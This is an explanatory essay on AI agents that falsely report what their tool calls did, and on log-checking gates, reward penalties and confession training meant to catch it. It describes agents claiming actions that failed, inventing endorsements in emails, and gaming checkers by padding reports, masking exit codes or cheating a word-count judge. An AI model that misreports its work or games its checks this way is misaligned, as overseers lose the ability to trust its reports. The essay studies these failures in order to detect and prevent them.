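In most of these cases, carefully comparing the agent's claims with the log would have stopped the false report before anyone acted on it. The two wrong verdicts both came from tools or harnesses that recorded an edit incorrectly, and checking the file would have revealed the error in each case.

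### Why the cases give no rates

One well-documented case proves that a failure can happen, and the sequence of calls often shows how. A single case can't show how often the failure happens, because nobody counts the runs in which the agent reported accurately. Calculating a rate from even 71 transcripts would require knowing the total number of conversations and how the testers chose them.

Published cases also over-represent failures that users notice. As an invented example, suppose that 100 of 1,000 false reports involve a missing file and the other 900 contain a wrong figure. If half of the missing files and 1% of the wrong figures lead to a public complaint, the public would see 50 cases of missing files and 9 of wrong figures. Missing files would make up 85% of the known cases but only 10% of the false reports. The real bias probably runs in this direction, since a user looks for a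 missing file sooner or later but may never recompute a total.

The Village comes closest to providing rates, because Tekofsky examined whole batches of emails. Most of the roughly 300 emails that the Claude agents tried to send contained false statements, but all seven from Gemini 2.5 Pro were truthful. This is weak evidence that Gemini was more honest, because seven emails may have been too few for inaccuracies to appear. The Claude agents' emails about the puzzle game mostly became inaccurate only after the first five to ten. GPT-5 also sent only seven emails, and some of them included made-up endorsements. The figures also do not measure misreported tool use, since many of the false statements were about other people's opinions of the agents' work.

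Agents in use have failed in the same ways as agents in the experiments. They have reported results without calling a tool, passed over visible errors and trusted actions that had no effect. The OpenClaw script is also a reason not to treat the 0% that Sethi and colleagues found for visible errors as a general rule, unless the tool had labelled the failed command "completed". Public complaints can't show whether agents handle visible errors better than silent ones.

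Some of the cases also arose in ways that those experiments did not cover. The fault-injection tests changed a tool's arguments or its results, but the false endorsement began when an agent misread an accurate email, and it spread through messages and notes. The agent that logged itself out had working tools and accurate results throughout. Tekofsky found no agent in the Village that stated an intention to lie, although 16 models had each run for dozens to hundreds of hours. A monitor that searched the agents' written reasoning for such statements would have missed every false claim described there. Comparing the claims with the original emails and votes would have caught the endorsement and the invented result.

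## Using log checks to gate reports and train agents

Checking a report against the log is most useful before a user acts on the report. A harness can use a *gate*, which sends a report that fails the check back to the agent for correction before anyone reads it. Developers can also use the results in training by giving lower scores to runs whose reports contain claims that the log contradicts.

### Returning a report for correction

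Take the agent that claimed to have created a ticket, installed a package, emailed the team, restarted a service and checked the error log. A gate would return this report with two log entries, the installer's exit status of 1 and the server's rejection of the email. The agent could then repeat both actions successfully or report that they had failed.

Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) propose a strict gate, *evidence-gated submission*, in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*. The harness accepts a task as complete only when the record of the run contains specific evidence in a known format. For a bug fix, the record must contain a changed file, a run of the developers' tests, its result, and a *commit* (a saved version of the code) that links the change to the result. A fixed rule then checks that the commit exists and changed something, and that the tests exited with status 0.

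Ng and colleagues call evidence "hard" if a program can check it without trusting what the model wrote. Hard evidence can still mislead. If the agent ran the tests as `pytest | tail -5`, the exit code of 0 comes from `tail` and can appear even when tests fail, so the harness should run the tests itself. The tests may also be too narrow. Ng and colleagues cite a study of a software benchmark in which 7.8% of plausible fixes failed when researchers ran more of the developers' tests.

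Their paper argues for the gate but does not test one. It examines the public documentation of 12 agent systems, 11 of which record tool outputs. Only two document a gate of this kind: GitHub's Copilot coding agent, which relies on developers' automated tests, and the benchmark OSWorld. Ng and colleagues also judged the minimum evidence needed to expose each of 32 false claims of success, including invented legal citations. Captured logs would have been enough in eight cases and a test run in seven. The other 17 would have needed something else, such as a citation lookup or a person's approval.

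*Coati* (2026), a system for agents that operate phone apps, provides a small test of gating. Without a gate, 9 of the agent's 112 claims of completion were false (8.0%), compared with 16 of the 299 claims that the gate accepted (5.4%). The difference could be due to chance. The gate rejected 61 claims over three trials. The agent went on to solve 40 of those tasks and reported failure on the other 21. Some of the rejected claims were probably true, because the gate rejected about 20 per trial, while the agent without a gate made only nine false claims in its single trial.

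A gate is more useful if it shows the agent what is missing. *ElephantBroker* (2026), a system that supplies agents with knowledge and procedures, returns messages such as "Step 3 requires a deployment receipt, not yet provided". In an example from *StructAgent* (2026), a system for long computer tasks, an agent had to enter 21 conference cities in a spreadsheet and claimed to be done after entering eight. The gate kept the task open until all 21 cells were full.

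Undetermined claims are easier to resolve at a gate than in a later audit, because the agent can still collect evidence. If the log shows only that a restart command exited with 0, the gate can have the agent send the service a request. If no evidence is available, the gate can label the claim "unverified" and pass it on. An earlier version of *Coati* lacked this label, and when two of 116 checks timed out, it reported the affected tasks as done.

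The evidence also has to be current. Suppose an agent runs the tests, edits another file and reports that all tests pass. The log contains a pass, but for an older version of the code. *Loop Engineering* (2026), a method for coordinating coding agents, stores a version with each piece of evidence and counts only evidence about the current version. *Correct Is Not Governed* (2026), which deals with records of agents' work, recommends keeping a failed attempt in the history even after a retry succeeds.

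### How strict a gate should be

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, tested two versions of a gate that checked tool calls before execution, rather than finished reports. In the milder version, the harness blocked a call that broke a rule and warned the model, which could override the block by sending the same call again. Compliance rose for five of seven models. In the stricter version, the harness ended the run after three violations of the same rule, and compliance fell for three models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.596 without a gate, 0.867 in the milder version and 0.530 in the stricter one.

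These results favour letting the agent correct itself, but an agent with unlimited attempts may eventually get a false claim past the checker. If a checker misses 10% of false claims, independently each time, an agent that keeps rewording the same false claim will succeed within three attempts 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³). A harness can limit the number of attempts and then release the report with the checker's verdicts attached.

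### A penalty for contradicted claims

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. A language model acting as the grader can reward false reports. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), a study of false claims of success, found that language models used as judges treat confident wording as evidence that a task is complete.

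*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that training may penalise agents for admitting to partial work, because a grader may prefer a report that claims the work is complete. The paper did not test this, but it notes that OpenAI similarly attributed o3's false accounts of what it had done to graders rewarding attempts that only looked successful.

A log check can add a penalty to the score:

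R = T − λ × C/N

Here R is the reward, T the task score, N the number of action claims in the report, C the number of those claims that the log contradicts, and λ the penalty weight. A report without action claims gets no penalty. In the report about the ticket, the package and the other actions, the log contradicts two of the five claims. With a task score of 0.6 and λ = 0.5, the reward is 0.6 − 0.5 × 2/5 = 0.4.

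If the agent had admitted the two failures, it would have kept the full 0.6, as long as T did not depend on the report. But if T came from a grader who took off more than 0.2 for admitting them, the false report would still earn more. The task score should therefore come from the system's state wherever possible.

An agent can also dilute a penalty based on the share of contradicted claims by adding trivial true ones. Adding 15 claims such as "I opened the settings file" cuts the share from 2/5 to 2/20 and the penalty from 0.2 to 0.05. A fixed penalty per contradicted claim would prevent this, but it would make long reports riskier, because the checker could wrongly flag any extra claim as contradicted.

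The formula also doesn't account for reports that claim too little. *MCAIR* (2026), a study of agents' completion reports, distinguishes reports that overstate what the agent completed from reports that omit a completed task. A developer who wants to discourage omissions could require the report to state the outcome of each action the user requested.

### What to do with undetermined claims

The formula treats undetermined claims as neutral. To treat them differently, we can add their number, U, with a weight u:

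R = T − λ × (C + uU)/N

With u = 0, claims that the log neither supports nor contradicts remain neutral. With u = 1, they are penalized as much as contradicted claims, and with a negative u, they receive a bonus. Supported claims should then receive the same bonus, or the agent would gain by leaving out evidence. If an agent restarts a service and the log shows only an exit status of 0, each choice of u encourages a different report.

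| Undetermined claims count as | Report this encourages | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| neutral | "I took care of the service" | a vague statement is hard to contradict, while a specific one might be wrong |
| bad | "The restart command exited with status 0" | the log supports this, while "the service is running" costs as much as a false claim |
| good | "The service is running again" | the claim earns a bonus and the log can't refute it |

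Elkoussy and Perez observed something like the first case in an experiment on questions about code. Their check required every identifier, file path and number in an answer to appear in some tool output. When they told Gemma-4-31B to answer only from retrieved evidence or refuse, the share of answers that passed rose from 1.6% to 13.1%. About three quarters of the passing answers were not correct. Elkoussy and Perez report that most of the gain came from refusals, which pass automatically because they contain no identifiers, paths or numbers to check. The gain came from a prompt, but a reward based on the same check would also favour refusals.

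Counting undetermined claims as bad encourages an agent to test the service when it can easily do so, because a passing test would support the stronger claim. If no test is available, the agent can report only the exit status, which the user then has to interpret. This scoring also penalizes true claims when the log is too incomplete to confirm them.

The neutral and good options both give the agent a reason to make the log less informative. If a build runs alone in a call and fails, the exit status contradicts the claim "the build succeeded". But if the agent adds `; echo done` to the command and the build prints no clear error, the claim becomes undetermined and the agent avoids the penalty.

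An agent can also make calls only to satisfy the checker. According to *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026), which describes a training method that scores steps as well as results, an agent can meet a reward's requirement for repeated attempts at a fix by rerunning the same test command. The method therefore subtracts points for patterns such as repeated calls and commands that do nothing. It gives no points for avoiding them, so the agent can't use this part of the score to offset failures elsewhere.

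Neutral treatment seems the least harmful of the three options if the report must cover each requested action and the developer checks some of the undetermined claims another way.

### How many claims to check

State checks can settle many claims that the log leaves open, but checking every claim may cost too much. The following numbers are an illustration. An agent is 70% sure that an effect occurred. It gains 0.1 for claiming the effect and loses 1 if a state check refutes the claim. If the developer checks a random share q of such claims, the agent's average gain from claiming is:

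0.1 − q × 0.3 × 1

This is positive when the developer checks less than a third of such claims (q < 1/3), so the agent then gains on average by making them. With a gain g, a loss L and confidence p, claiming is worthwhile on average when p > 1 − g/(qL), so the more claims the developer checks, the surer the agent must be.

| Share of claims checked | Claiming pays if the agent is more than |
|---|---|
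| 10% | 0% sure |
| 20% | 50% sure |
| 33% | 70% sure |
| 50% | 80% sure |
| 100% | 90% sure |

The average effect on training depends on the share of claims checked multiplied by the penalty for each false claim found. Checking one claim in 30 with a penalty of 10 would have the same average effect as checking one in three with a penalty of 1. But with fewer checks and a larger penalty, most false claims would go unpunished and a few would be penalized heavily, which makes the training signal noisier. The choice of claims to check must also be unpredictable, since an agent could otherwise learn to make false claims only where they won't be checked.

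False alarms can make training favour silence over true claims. If the developer checked every claim with a checker that wrongly flagged 38% of true ones, an agent that was certain of a true claim would lose 0.28 on average by making it. Maxwell's checker wrongly flagged 38% of sound replies in its test with working tools.

The model does not need to do this arithmetic, because training reinforces whatever earns more reward on average. That average depends on how often such claims are true, so an agent that is "70% sure" but right only half the time will lose more reward than its confidence implies.

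### Training on tool calls

No published study appears to isolate the effect of rewarding reports for agreeing with a tool-call log. The closest work rewards the calls themselves.

Elkoussy and Perez trained one small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on 300 tasks with artificial arithmetic tools, and tested it on 360 longer tasks. They wrote rules about which tools an agent must call, in what order and with which arguments. Half the reward came from following these rules, a quarter from the correctness of the final answer, and a quarter from the similarity of the calls to a reference sequence.

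| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average compliance score | 0.562 | 0.775 |
| Correct answers | 13.4% | 57.2% |
| Average tool calls per task | 50.5 | 9.1 |

Accuracy also rose from 7.7% to 46.2% on call patterns left out of training, so the model did not merely memorise sequences. The reward used the log only to score the procedure and a numerical answer, so an agent that followed the procedure and then falsely claimed to have emailed the result would have lost no reward.

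Two other training projects also have no term in their reward formulas for what the agent tells the user. *Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2026), which trains agents for workplace software, computes the reward from the list of tool calls and adds a small bonus for reading a record back after creating it, which in effect rewards a state check. *EnvFactory* (2026), which builds practice environments for agents, bases the reward on how well the calls match a reference sequence and on the final state of the database, with a penalty for long sequences of calls.

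### Training models to admit that they can't act

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Tool Hallucination via Reliability Alignment*, trained models to avoid bad tool calls. They use "tool hallucination" to mean choosing an unsuitable or invented tool, repeating a call needlessly, sending a malformed request or inventing an argument. Their method, Relign, lets the model ask the user for information or switch to another tool instead of making a bad call.

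The researchers first fine-tuned the models on 10,000 examples. In 6,000 of these, they had replaced the right tools or removed necessary details from the request. They then used *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses, one preferred to the other. GPT-4o classified the models' attempts, and the pairs ranked a correct call first, asking or switching second, and a hallucinated call last.

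The share of hallucinated calls fell from 49–57% to 15–18% in three models. For Llama 3.1, the share of tasks passed without a hallucinated result rose from 65.3% to 77.2%. StepTool, an earlier method that rewards progress at each step, left the hallucination rate almost unchanged.

These labels apply to tool calls rather than to the agent's reports about them. If a user asks for the weather without naming a city and the agent looks up London, the call is hallucinated, but the report "I looked up the weather in London" is true. The ranking would still be useful for reports, because an admission of failure scores higher than an invented success even though neither completes the task.

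Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) found in *The Reasoning Trap* that training for task success can make fabrication worse. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning on tasks that require tools. Before and after training, they tested whether the model would invent or misuse tools when it had none, or only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a weather question.

| Version of the model | Hallucination with no tool | Hallucination with an irrelevant tool | Task reward |
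|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained to call tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained to reason, then call tools | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |
| The same, then DPO for honesty | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

Hallucination also rose when the researchers trained the model only on mathematics problems. In the DPO stage, they trained the model to prefer an honest admission when the right tool was missing and a correct call when it was available. This reduced hallucination but also removed about half of the gain in task reward.

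Yin and colleagues tested two remedies on one model, which is too little evidence for their conclusion that reducing hallucination unavoidably makes a model less useful. Xu and colleagues reduced hallucination while task success rose. Most tasks in their Relign tests were unsolvable, which may have favoured a model that had learned to ask or decline, though success also improved on the solvable ones. Neither study compared reports with logs, so penalising claims that logs contradict might reduce usefulness less or more than the remedies they tested.

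### A separate reward for honesty

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the only one of these training methods that rewards a model's account of its own conduct. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answered, it received a further message requesting a *confession*, which listed the instructions the answer should have followed, stated whether it had followed each one, and named any uncertainties. A judge model scored the confession for honesty, and this score did not affect the reward for the answer.

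In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. OpenAI defines this figure as a share of all cases, so the share of violations that went unconfessed must be higher. For example, if the model broke instructions in a fifth of cases, it would have failed to confess to 22% of its violations.

OpenAI also trained the model with a weak judge that was bad at counting words. The model learned to cheat by writing "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words. Its confessions still became more accurate, and it eventually admitted nearly all its violations.

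Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain this with an argument much like the one about state checks. If the judge accepts a false denial half the time, confessing earns more reward when the judge accepts an honest confession more often than that. This is likely, because a model that cheated can usually show how. Solving the original task may be much harder than cheating at it, so the same argument does not apply to the reward for the answer.

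The penalty formula uses a single reward for both the task and the report. A developer could split them by asking the agent for a separate list of completed and failed actions and scoring that list only against the log. The ordinary report could still mislead, so the user would need to see the list as well.

The confession judge did not have labels showing what had happened, and OpenAI does not describe a comparison with tool-call logs. Most missed confessions came from confusion, including cases where the model did not realise it had made a mistake. Confessions are therefore unlikely to reveal errors the agent has not noticed. Barak and colleagues add that a model may answer questions honestly without volunteering a problem that nobody asked about.

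Researchers could isolate the effect of log checks by training two copies of a model on the same tasks with the same task score, and penalising only one for claims that the log contradicts. They would need state checks to decide which claims were false, because the penalised copy might have learned to make false claims that the log can't refute. They would also have to count the claims in each report, because a copy that had only become vaguer would otherwise look more honest.
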